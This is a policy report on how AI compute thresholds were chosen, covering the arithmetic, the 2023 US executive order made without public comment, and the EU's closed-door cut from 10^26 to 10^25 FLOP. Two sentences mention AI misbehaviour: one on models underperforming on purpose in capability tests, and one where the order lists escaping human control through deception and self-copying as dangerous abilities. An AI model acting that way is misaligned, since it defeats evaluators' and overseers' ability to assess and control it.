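# Public Participation in Setting AI Compute Thresholds and Reporting Rules

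## What is a compute threshold, and what does setting one decide?

A compute threshold is a figure, set in a law or government order, for the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Developers whose models exceed it have extra duties, which may include notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious accidents. Since 2023 the US federal government, the European Union, California and New York have all adopted such figures, most of them either 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their procedures for doing so differed widely, with some inviting written objections from anyone and others taking place in private.

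### Counting operations

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them using data until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, which are easy to confuse with this total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running continuously at that speed, one chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week and need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25.

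Developers therefore use thousands of chips at once, and the sum is a simple multiplication: number of chips, times operations per second per chip, times the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, times the seconds of training. Take 10,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

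These inputs are typical. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission with the same title as Heim and Koessler's, put the Nvidia H100 at close to 10^15 operations a second. They put typical utilisation between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and typical training time at two to four months. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s.

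Developers can check the answer by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. For the Llama model this gives 3.8 × 10^25, against 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. Across 23 models, though, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. In the example, that leaves a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 × 10^25, all above the EU's line. If a developer's estimate is 1.1 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the line.

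### What the example run owes

The example run is three times the EU's figure and less than a third of the figure in the US executive order of 2023. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities on a par with the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce Europe-wide risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It may argue in its notification that the model lacks these capabilities, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The US order's general figure was 10^26, so the same developer would have had nothing to report about this model.

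Small changes of plan can move a training run across these thresholds. The 10,000 chips pass 10^25 on day 29 but would take about 289 days to pass 10^26, longer than developers normally train. A cluster of 100,000 chips, a size that Elon Musk's company xAI reached in July 2024, gets to 10^26 in 29 days. So the choice between the two thresholds determines which companies have any obligations, and at any given time it may determine this for most companies in the field.

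### The case for the measure

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators concerned about harm can use training compute as a rough proxy for it. They start from scaling laws, the observed regularity that models trained with more computation make fewer errors on the task they learn from. Fewer errors tend to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater potential for misuse and wider reliance on the model. Heim and Koessler agree that testing abilities directly tracks risk more closely, but a model can't be tested until it exists, experts disagree about which tests are adequate, and a developer can choose tests that favor its model or have the model underperform on purpose. Training compute is a single number that a company can estimate before training starts, and the company has good reason to do so given the money at stake. Cloud providers can also check the number without seeing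 a developer's code or data.

Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold spares small developers. At the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume for renting an H100, the 90-day example run costs about $39 million in chip time alone. Similarly, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of a model at the EU's threshold in the tens of millions of euros. University laboratories and most start-ups do not spend that much on one model.

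Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter, an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine what the developer must do. They compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create, even though harm doesn't begin at exactly that number.

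Even as a filter the measure has weaknesses, and its defenders concede most of them. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy for risk" because operations, errors, abilities and harm are only loosely related to one another. Better algorithms steadily lower the computation that a given ability takes, so models under a fixed line grow more capable every year. Developers can also shift computation to stages that the thresholds don't count. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 in a model that does more computation for each answer, and no existing threshold covers that extra computation. In 2024 Heim and Koessler dismissed the computation used to refine a model after its main training run as usually about 1% of the total. A year later Erben, Heim and colleagues reported that the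 Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of its budget for the R1 model on that stage, and admitted that they would probably not have foreseen it. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, add that a developer might stop training just below the line and release a worse model. Regulators also depend on the developers' own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that neither the EU nor the US has built an independent technical means of checking them.

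### Where the arithmetic stops

These calculations don't determine where to set the threshold. If it is too low, companies face requirements for models that turn out to be harmless, and regulators spend their few experts on them. If it is too high, a dangerous model may reach the public without anyone outside the company having examined it. How many needless assessments to accept in order to catch one more dangerous model is a question about values and about who bears the consequences, and engineers have no special authority on it. Erben and colleagues list the choice of which models to capture among the questions that are "difficult to answer from a purely scientific perspective". They recommend 10^26, arguing that 10^25 catches too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they suggest aiming to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But they also say that 10^25 may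 be reasonable, depending on what the regulator is trying to achieve.

Raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP can greatly reduce the number of models it covers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP as of about mid-2025. Of those it could estimate numerically, only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26.

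Leaving a threshold unchanged is also a decision, because the number of models above it grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator that wants to watch a handful of leading companies would have to keep raising its threshold, while one concerned with a fixed level of ability would have to lower it, because models need less compute over time to reach that ability. Heim and Koessler present both arguments without claiming that either is stronger in general.

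Specialists who worry about different risks propose very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements that would ban training above some limit. In the four that name a limit, it ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

Even defining "training compute" involves choices of this sort. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. The EU's lawmakers chose a cumulative total that includes later refinement. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that has a model write 100 practice texts and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100, unless the texts are public. It may leave out failed experiments, safety testing, and the training of any older "parent" model whose outputs it uses to teach the new one. These choices affect which models cross the threshold.

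### The figure, the duty and the power to change them

A compute threshold has no effect until lawmakers attach a duty to it, though arguments about thresholds tend to focus on the number. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies, which Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe, uses 10^25, as the EU does. Above that figure the rule forbids certain investments, and above a much lower one, 10^23, investors must notify the Treasury. The 2023 executive order asked less of developers than the EU does, requiring them to tell the government about large training runs, describe how they protected the model from theft and share safety test results. Heim and Koessler suggest, as a rule of thumb, setting higher thresholds for heavier duties. Someone who objects to 10^25 may therefore be objecting to the duties attached to it.

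The drafters must also decide who may change the threshold later, which may matter more than the starting value because the technology is moving so fast. The 2023 order required the US Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly after consulting other parts of government. In the EU, the Commission is responsible for updates. A legislature could instead write a moving figure into the law, such as one tenth of the largest known training run, which would leave no one with discretion. Erben and colleagues warn that a leading company could then shift the threshold for everyone by choosing what to disclose about its own runs.

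### Four ways of making the decision

An executive order is a signed instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It relies on powers the president already has under the Constitution or a statute, so Congress does not vote on it, and no general law requires the White House to publish a draft or take comments. The 2023 order set the figure of 10^26 this way, without public comment. An order can be issued quickly, but a later president can revoke it by signing another, as Donald Trump did with this one in January 2025.

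Notice and comment is the normal way for a US agency to make a binding rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposal and invites written comments from anyone, including companies, trade associations and private citizens. The agency must consider the comments and explain its reasoning when it issues the final rule. It does not have to follow the majority of comments, but a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection. The proposal is not binding until the agency issues a final rule, and the agency can leave it unfinished.

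A trilogue is a private negotiation over a proposed EU law. After the European Commission proposes the law, the European Parliament (elected by citizens) and the Council (ministers of the member states) each settle their own position. Their negotiators then meet, with the Commission taking part, until they agree on a single text, which Parliament and Council must still approve by vote. Outsiders can read the opening positions and the final text, but they seldom see the offers in between. The EU's figure of 10^25 came out of such talks.

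A delegated act lets the Commission amend or supplement non-essential parts of an EU law without passing a new law. Parliament and Council grant this power in the law itself and can withdraw it. Once the Commission has adopted an act, either can block it by objecting within a set period, but neither can rewrite it. Article 51 gives the Commission this power over the 10^25 figure, so that the threshold can "reflect the state of the art".

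### Three senses of legitimacy

People affected by a threshold may accept it, even if they dislike the number, because they regard the decision as legitimate. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds for that acceptance. Input legitimacy means people accept a decision because they or their elected representatives took part in making it, while output legitimacy means they accept it because it solves the problem well. Vivien Schmidt, also a political scientist, added throughput legitimacy in a 2013 article on democracy in the EU. It concerns the process between participation and results, and depends on whether officials work openly, give reasons, answer for what they do and listen to those who come forward.

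A threshold can have one of the three kinds of legitimacy without the others. A few well-informed officials meeting in private might choose a figure that catches every dangerous model and no harmless one, which would give it strong output legitimacy but almost no input or throughput legitimacy. An agency might publish every document, answer every letter and still choose badly. Scholars disagree about whether public participation makes a threshold any more legitimate. Output legitimacy is harder to judge here than in most fields because it requires an agreed standard of success. A start-up that wants to be left alone and a campaigner who fears one missed catastrophe would judge the same figure very differently.

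## How did the 2023 US executive order set its figure without public comment?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order is long and mostly covers other matters, such as discrimination, jobs and the government's own use of AI. Its compute thresholds take up one paragraph of section 4.2. The White House published no draft of them, and nobody outside government had a formal chance to object to the numbers. Rule-making law allowed this only because of the statute Biden relied on and the kind of document the Commerce Department then sent to companies.

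### What section 4.2 required

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." It defines this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that learns from broad data, works in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. The full text is in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies, under the title *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023).

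A company had to describe its current and planned training runs and how it guarded them against sophisticated attackers. It had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters that training produces) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to write guidance for such tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself, but the order did not require them to run any. Separately, owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each one had, whether or not they trained models themselves.

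Nobody can tell from that definition, before training, whether a planned model will be able to help someone build a weapon. Section 4.2 therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions for the models and clusters it covered, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. Commerce did not have to consult anyone outside the government. Until it acted, the interim figures were 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. For clusters of machines in a single data center on a fast shared network, the figure was 10^20 operations per second.

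The cluster figure is about the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which reached the general model figure of 10^26 operations in 29 days in the earlier example. The order thus covered both the largest training runs and the machines that could complete one in about a month.

### Why the law required no comment

President Biden could put a figure in the order without publishing a proposal or answering comments because the Administrative Procedure Act, the source of the notice-and-comment requirement, binds agencies, not the president. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the Act. The case was a dispute over the 1990 census, for which the president had sent the final figures to Congress. The Act neither names nor excludes the president, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that, given the separation of powers, this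 silence was not enough to bring him under it.

The Commerce Department is an agency, however, and would ordinarily have had to consult the public before imposing a general duty on companies. But Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry toward national defense. Section 709 of that Act, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts regulations issued under the Act from the ordinary rule-making procedure and prescribes a shorter one. The agency must publish the regulation, allow at least 30 days for comment, consider every comment and respond in writing when it issues the final version. If urgent and compelling circumstances make this impracticable, the agency may issue a temporary regulation at once and take comments before making it final.

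All of this applies to "any regulation", and the section does not mention orders or surveys. Until Congress rewrote the section in October 1992, any "rule, regulation, or order" under the Act had to carry a statement that officials had consulted industry representatives, or that special circumstances had prevented this. The safeguard was weak because officials did not have to consult the public, and a false statement did not invalidate the measure. The 1992 version gave everyone a right to comment on regulations but dropped the requirement for orders.

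### A survey before any rule

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which allows for a questionnaire. An earlier order had delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that handles export controls and surveys of the defense industry. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a questionnaire to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the models in question. BIS later recorded in the Federal Register (2024) that answering was mandatory. It did not propose a rule until September of that year. Its notice omits the names and number of the companies, and the Act keeps their answers confidential, so the public could not learn which companies had reported what.

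The Paperwork Reduction Act might have given the public one other chance to comment, since it requires an agency to invite comments before it puts a new set of questions to ten or more people or firms. But BIS already had a general approval for surveys of American industry, and in September 2024 it announced that it would use this approval for the order's reports. The January survey probably relied on it too.

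A survey reaches only companies the agency already knows about, and it covers a single point in time, whereas the order called for information "on an ongoing basis". BIS later proposed a regulation for its standing quarterly reports, which suggests that it thought section 709 applied to those. It could have started with a regulation. Ninety days left room for a 30-day comment period, though the schedule would have been tight because officials also had to read the comments and write replies. A temporary regulation would have let BIS collect the first reports on time while comments came in, so the need for speed explains only part of the choice to use a survey.

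The small number of companies may explain more of it. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use". A questionnaire was practical with so few firms, and it meant that the only outsiders involved in the process were the firms that had to report.

### Where 10^26 came from

The order does not explain why it uses 10^26, and BIS gave no reason when it copied the figure into its proposed rule. The officials who chose the figure do not appear to have publicly explained their choice in detail. The available evidence is three documents from 2023, all written by people outside government.

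In April 2023, Jason Matheny recommended using the Defense Production Act, which the order later relied on, to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models. He made the recommendation in *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Matheny was the president of RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military, and had earlier worked in the White House. His example for training runs was 10^27 "bit operations", a different unit from the operations counted in the order. If he multiplied each operation by the number of bits it handles, as US export rules for chips do, his figure equals about 6 × 10^25 operations on the 16-bit numbers common in training. He did not define the unit, so the comparison is loose.

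The figure was in print by July 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed how a regulator might define the models that deserve oversight. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and a law firm, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. An appendix mentions a threshold of "for example" 10^26 FLOP, right after stating that the authors have no definite recommendation. The paper gives much the same reasons for using compute as Heim and Koessler gave a year later, but it does not derive the figure. A footnote estimates that such a run would cost about $100 million or more in compute, and the rental price used earlier gives a similar sum, about $125 million. The paper also suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as algorithms improve, much as US law adjusts sums of money for inflation, but the order contains no such formula.

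The order's wording is some evidence that its drafters knew this paper. The paper lists evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation" as a dangerous ability, and the order uses nearly the same phrase, "through means of deception or obfuscation". The order's other two examples, weapons made by non-experts and automated cyberattacks, also have counterparts in the paper, which lists personalized disinformation as well. But someone who advised on both texts could have carried the phrase across, and a shared phrase does not show where the number came from.

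In September, six weeks before the order, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked in the White House, told another Senate subcommittee that developers should have to protect models above 10^26 operations against theft (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott 2023). He described this threshold as "several times larger than any AI system made before". Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* calls the order's threshold arbitrary but repeats a rumor that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The simplest explanation is that the drafters wanted a round power of ten just above every existing model, so that the duty would begin with the next generation. This fits the documents, but it's an inference.

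RAND's influence on the order went beyond testimony. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, charged that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in the drafting, above all in section 4. Cruz wrote as an opponent, and part of his letter relays a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts. But he also noted that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help, which a RAND spokesperson described as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's proposals, which overstates the match. Alstott wanted binding security duties and an independent assessment that could hold back an unsafe model, while section 4.2 requires only reports. He also wanted the rules to cover clusters of more than 10,000 chips, about a tenth of the size that the order's figure implies.

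The lower figure for biological models has even less history. Matheny and Alstott proposed no separate compute threshold for them, and Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models of this kind out of their scheme. BIS later planned to cover these models in a separate survey instead of the proposed rule, and a survey is another kind of document that section 709 does not mention.

### What outsiders could say in 2023

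In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a request for information on national priorities for AI, which anyone could answer. The questions included which standards, regulations or investments would protect people's rights and safety, whether voluntary or mandatory oversight would help, and how to reduce risks to national security. People could suggest a compute threshold in their answers, but the request did not propose a figure for them to comment on.

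Some replies did suggest a threshold. In *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called compute a straightforward basis for one. They wanted the government to consult the experts building the models when choosing the technical thresholds, and to keep those thresholds flexible. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence (Response to the OSTP Request for Information)*, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, recommended that developers report training runs "above a certain threshold", but its summary gives no figure. The idea of a reporting threshold therefore reached the White House through a public channel, but the people who sent it belonged to a small circle. Markus Anderljung was also the first author of the July paper, and Lennart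 Heim, who co-wrote the reply with him, also co-wrote the Heim and Koessler paper.

Companies had closer contact with the White House. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July seven companies, including these four, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, with GPT-4 as one of the reference points. The 10^26 threshold was meant to capture a similar set of models, but the text of the commitments contains no compute figure. There is no public record of what, if anything, the companies told officials privately about thresholds.

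Anderljung and colleagues wrote that it was not their role to decide exactly which models regulation should cover, and that the question needed input from a wider range of people. They also advised seeking detailed input from academia and civil society before implementing any of their proposals, because regulators depend on industry for expertise. Within four months, the executive order put their example number into force as an interim figure without that consultation.

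Objections followed in the press and in academic papers. In July 2024, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist at the AI company Cohere, argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. She is one of 24 people listed as authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*, which states that a listed author does not necessarily endorse every claim in it. In ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, from September 2024, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what happens if 10^26 is the size of the model needed to cure cancer. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, defended compute as, by general consensus, the best measure available. ABC News also reports that the people who wrote such rules concede that the rules are an imperfect starting point. Hooker and Horowitz raised their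 objections before BIS opened its proposed rule to comment, so no official had a duty to answer them.

### Did the Defense Production Act cover AI reports?

This approach worked only if the Defense Production Act covered it. Otherwise, Commerce would have needed another statute or a new one from Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) noted a week after the signing that Biden had applied a 73-year-old national security law to a booming industry, and some lawyers thought he had stretched it.

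Ashley Mehra, then a law student at Yale, sets out the objection in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), written for the Mercatus Center, a research center that favors free markets. The Act lets the president collect information that is necessary or appropriate to administering it, so she argues that the information must serve the Act's purpose, which is to secure supplies for national defense. Presidents had used the Act to get more of something the country needed: Truman and Eisenhower for military contracts and minerals, Reagan for microelectronics, and Trump and Biden for vaccines during the pandemic. AI was not in short supply, and she argues that the reports looked more like groundwork for future regulation. She adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in broad statutory wording.

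The government had made its case a few months earlier in the Federal Register notice accompanying the proposed rule. BIS pointed out that section 705 expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Makers of military vehicles, signals equipment and cybersecurity software were already building AI models into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies could supply advanced models, whether the models behaved reliably, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. On this reading, safety tests provide information about the quality of a military supply. The government also needed to know what hostile users might do with such models, to decide whether the defense industry required new investment.

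Part of Mehra's case relies on the wrong sections of the order. She quotes passages about labeling AI content, ethical development and discrimination as the order's grounds, but these come from its opening sections, which set policy for the whole government. Section 4.2 gives its own justification, which is the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI, including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. Mehra also accepts that the wording on information gives the president considerable discretion, and that courts would probably defer to an order making AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. The two sides therefore differ little on the power to collect information and disagree mainly about what the information was for.

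BIS has strong legal grounds for asking how many companies can build these models and how well they guard them. Test results on whether a model can copy itself are harder to describe as facts about military supply, and quarterly reporting with no end date looks more like supervision than an industry study. No court appears to have ruled on BIS's authority to require these reports before Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

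Mehra's remedy would not have given the public a say either. She recommends a rewritten executive order aimed at foreign threats. She notes that Congress had introduced more than 120 bills on AI and passed only a handful, and she expects any agency with broad new powers to come to depend on the largest AI firms for expertise.

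## How did the EU's figure move from 10^26 to 10^25 in closed negotiations?

The EU took much longer than the White House to set a compute threshold, and far more people contributed to the law that contains it. Lawmakers worked on the AI Act for three years, but the threshold came late. On 28 November 2023, the draft before the member states' governments used 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as the US executive order issued four weeks earlier. By 6 December, the draft used 10^25. Neither version was public when it was written, and most of the evidence about the change comes from leaks and a restricted paper that the Council later released.

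### Two public positions and no threshold

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI by use. It would ban a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and place almost no requirements on most others. The year before, the Commission had consulted the public on a white paper and received more than 1,200 responses. It was not proposing rules for general-purpose models, so respondents had no compute threshold to comment on. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm that followed the negotiations, attributes the absence of such rules to how little the general public knew about these models in 2021. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, adds that a company supplying a ready-trained model for someone else's product would only have had to cooperate with the product's maker.

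The Council then worked out its position under a series of presidencies, which rotate among member states every six months. Slovenia left general-purpose AI out, and France brought it back in for systems that might be put to high-risk uses. The version that ministers agreed under the Czech presidency in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT, applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. It left the details to a later implementing act, which the Commission adopts under the supervision of a committee of national officials. Kutterer explains that postponing the details avoided a clash between governments that increasingly disagreed. She also notes that a provider could have escaped the requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms.

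Parliament moved more slowly and so had time to react to ChatGPT. In June 2023 it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. A new Article 28b would have put duties on developers of every "foundation model", regardless of size. Parliament used the term for a model that is trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, involve independent experts in doing so, and document the computing power they used. Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, points out that Parliament also wanted a new AI Office to issue guidelines on when a training run counts as "large", but nothing in the text made legal duties depend on whether a run met that description.

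Trilogues began that month. A citizen who had read both published positions would have had no reason to expect a compute threshold.

### Tiers, then deadlock

In October 2023, Spain, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a plan with three tiers. *Statement GPAI AI Act* (2024) summarizes the plan from the perspective of Hub France IA, a French AI association. All foundation models would have transparency duties, and "very capable" ones, which the law would identify by computing power, would have more. A further tier would cover widely used general-purpose systems, identified by their number of registered business or retail users. The business-user trigger originated in this last tier.

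Agreement seemed close after the trilogue of 24 October, and Parliament gave up its demand for the same rules for all foundation models. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define the top tier. According to Taylor Wessing, the Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act coming into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act so that it could legislate on such an important decision. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* reports that Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the bill, responded with four preliminary criteria containing firm thresholds. Their insistence is probably why the Act contains a figure.

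The talks broke down on 9 November at a technical meeting of the Council, where French, German and Italian officials opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early. The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. They also wanted to protect Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which feared that strict rules would leave them further behind American and Chinese rivals. Instead of binding rules backed by sanctions, the governments proposed that developers regulate themselves through a code of conduct. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, objected that a code without outside checks or penalties is not mandatory in any useful sense, and that it would shift compliance costs to the thousands of businesses and public agencies that build on the models.

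The Commission tried to save the tiers on 19 November. Its new text replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", asked all providers for basic documentation, and added duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Commission would at first measure by computing power. Codes of practice would set out the details, and the text mentioned no sanctions. Negotiators discussed the proposal on 21 November but did not agree, and Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported no progress at another meeting on 27 November.

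### The note of 28 November

The next day the Spanish Presidency sent *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023), document 16097/23, to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, who prepare the Council's decisions. It was marked LIMITE, which means officials may share it within the EU institutions and national governments but may not publish it. The Presidency wanted a new negotiating mandate for the trilogue of 6 December, and an annex set out the rules it proposed to offer.

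Under this draft, a model could be classified as a systemic risk in any of three ways. It could have high-impact capabilities, which the draft presumed if training used more than 10^26 FLOP. It could have a significant impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the draft presumed once the model was available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Or the AI Office could decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that the model was equivalent to one that met either criterion. A provider could try to show that its model was an exception.

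The business-user figure probably comes from the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which uses 10,000 business users in the Union as part of its test for powerful online platforms. Kutterer observes that the negotiators borrowed from that law, including its procedure for contesting a classification. The Presidency gave no source or argument for 10^26. It may have copied the figure from the US order, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

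The Presidency also proposed that the Commission update both figures by implementing act, which Parliament cannot veto. It told the ambassadors that such acts keep governments more involved. It planned to insist on implementing acts while asking where governments could accept delegated acts, which Parliament can block. On the model rules, it asked whether the ambassadors could accept the package, whether they would allow the codes of practice to cover energy use, and whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models. It did not ask separately about either figure.

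The compute presumption would not have covered any model on the market, since even GPT-4 had reportedly used only about a fifth of 10^26 operations. Only the business-user presumption could have applied to an existing model immediately. OpenAI's models were the most likely to qualify, though nobody had published a count of their business users as the draft defined them.

### What had changed by 6 December

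Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that the ambassadors were due to discuss the Presidency's approach on 1 December, with France, Germany and Italy still withholding support. The next surviving version is the fourth, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from 6 December, the day the final trilogue began. It leaked almost immediately, and on 7 December the news site Euractiv reported the new figure. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) passed the report on to people who follow open-source policy.

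| | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP, counted cumulatively |
| 10,000 business users | Enough for systemic-risk status | One criterion among several when the Commission considers a model |
| Updates to the figures | Implementing act | Delegated act |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk, which must also undergo adversarial testing |
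| Notice to the Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the criteria | Within two weeks of meeting them, or of learning that the model will |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations meant that it covered one or a few models instead of none. Deutsch (2023), in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*, reported experts' view that only GPT-4 would automatically qualify. She had seen the document, but she described the threshold as operations per second, when it is a total number of operations. Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, named GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two others. The difference between the two figures mattered more as models grew. By mid-2025, dozens of known models had reached 10^25, while very few were known to have passed 10^26.

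The word "cumulative" also widened coverage by counting the compute used to refine a model later. Other changes narrowed it. A small model would no longer qualify automatically because it had many customers; the Commission would have to designate it. That helps companies whose products gain users faster than their computing budgets grow, which could in time have included Mistral. Developers below the threshold also no longer had to evaluate their models. Compared with the November draft, the December draft was stricter for the few largest developers and lighter for everyone else.

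The document seems to have been drafted hastily. After removing market reach from the main list, the drafters left in a reference to "points a) and b)", so point b referred to itself. The clause presuming market reach at 10,000 business users has an opening square bracket but no closing one, which suggests that the negotiators had not settled it. The clause was kept in the Act as one of the criteria in Annex XIII.

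### Did anyone explain the cut?

Kutterer, citing a study by the policy group The Future Society, reports that the negotiators debated figures from 10^21 to 10^26, a hundred-thousand-fold range, but she does not record who wanted which. At a press conference on 11 December, the Commission said that it had chosen the criterion to include important generative AI models, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. Asked in effect which companies it covered, officials replied that companies were best placed to assess this. In a later set of questions and answers, the Commission said that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. The Act's preamble justifies using training compute as an approximation of ability and calls the figure an initial one. None of these statements mentions 10^26 or explains why the negotiators abandoned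 it.

The most likely reason is that 10^26 conflicted with the draft's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match the most advanced models. That figure is five times GPT-4's reported training compute, so the presumption would have missed the model that set the standard. A threshold of 10^25 covers GPT-4, and it fits the Commission's remark about including important models.

The lower figure may also have been part of a bargain. Parliament had wanted broad duties, and between the two drafts it lost the automatic business-user trigger and the evaluation duty for all models. It may have received the lower compute figure and the switch to delegated acts in return. France and Germany would have found this exchange easy to accept, since no European company had a model near 10^25. The two explanations are compatible, but both are inferences from the texts, and no negotiator's public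 account settles the matter.

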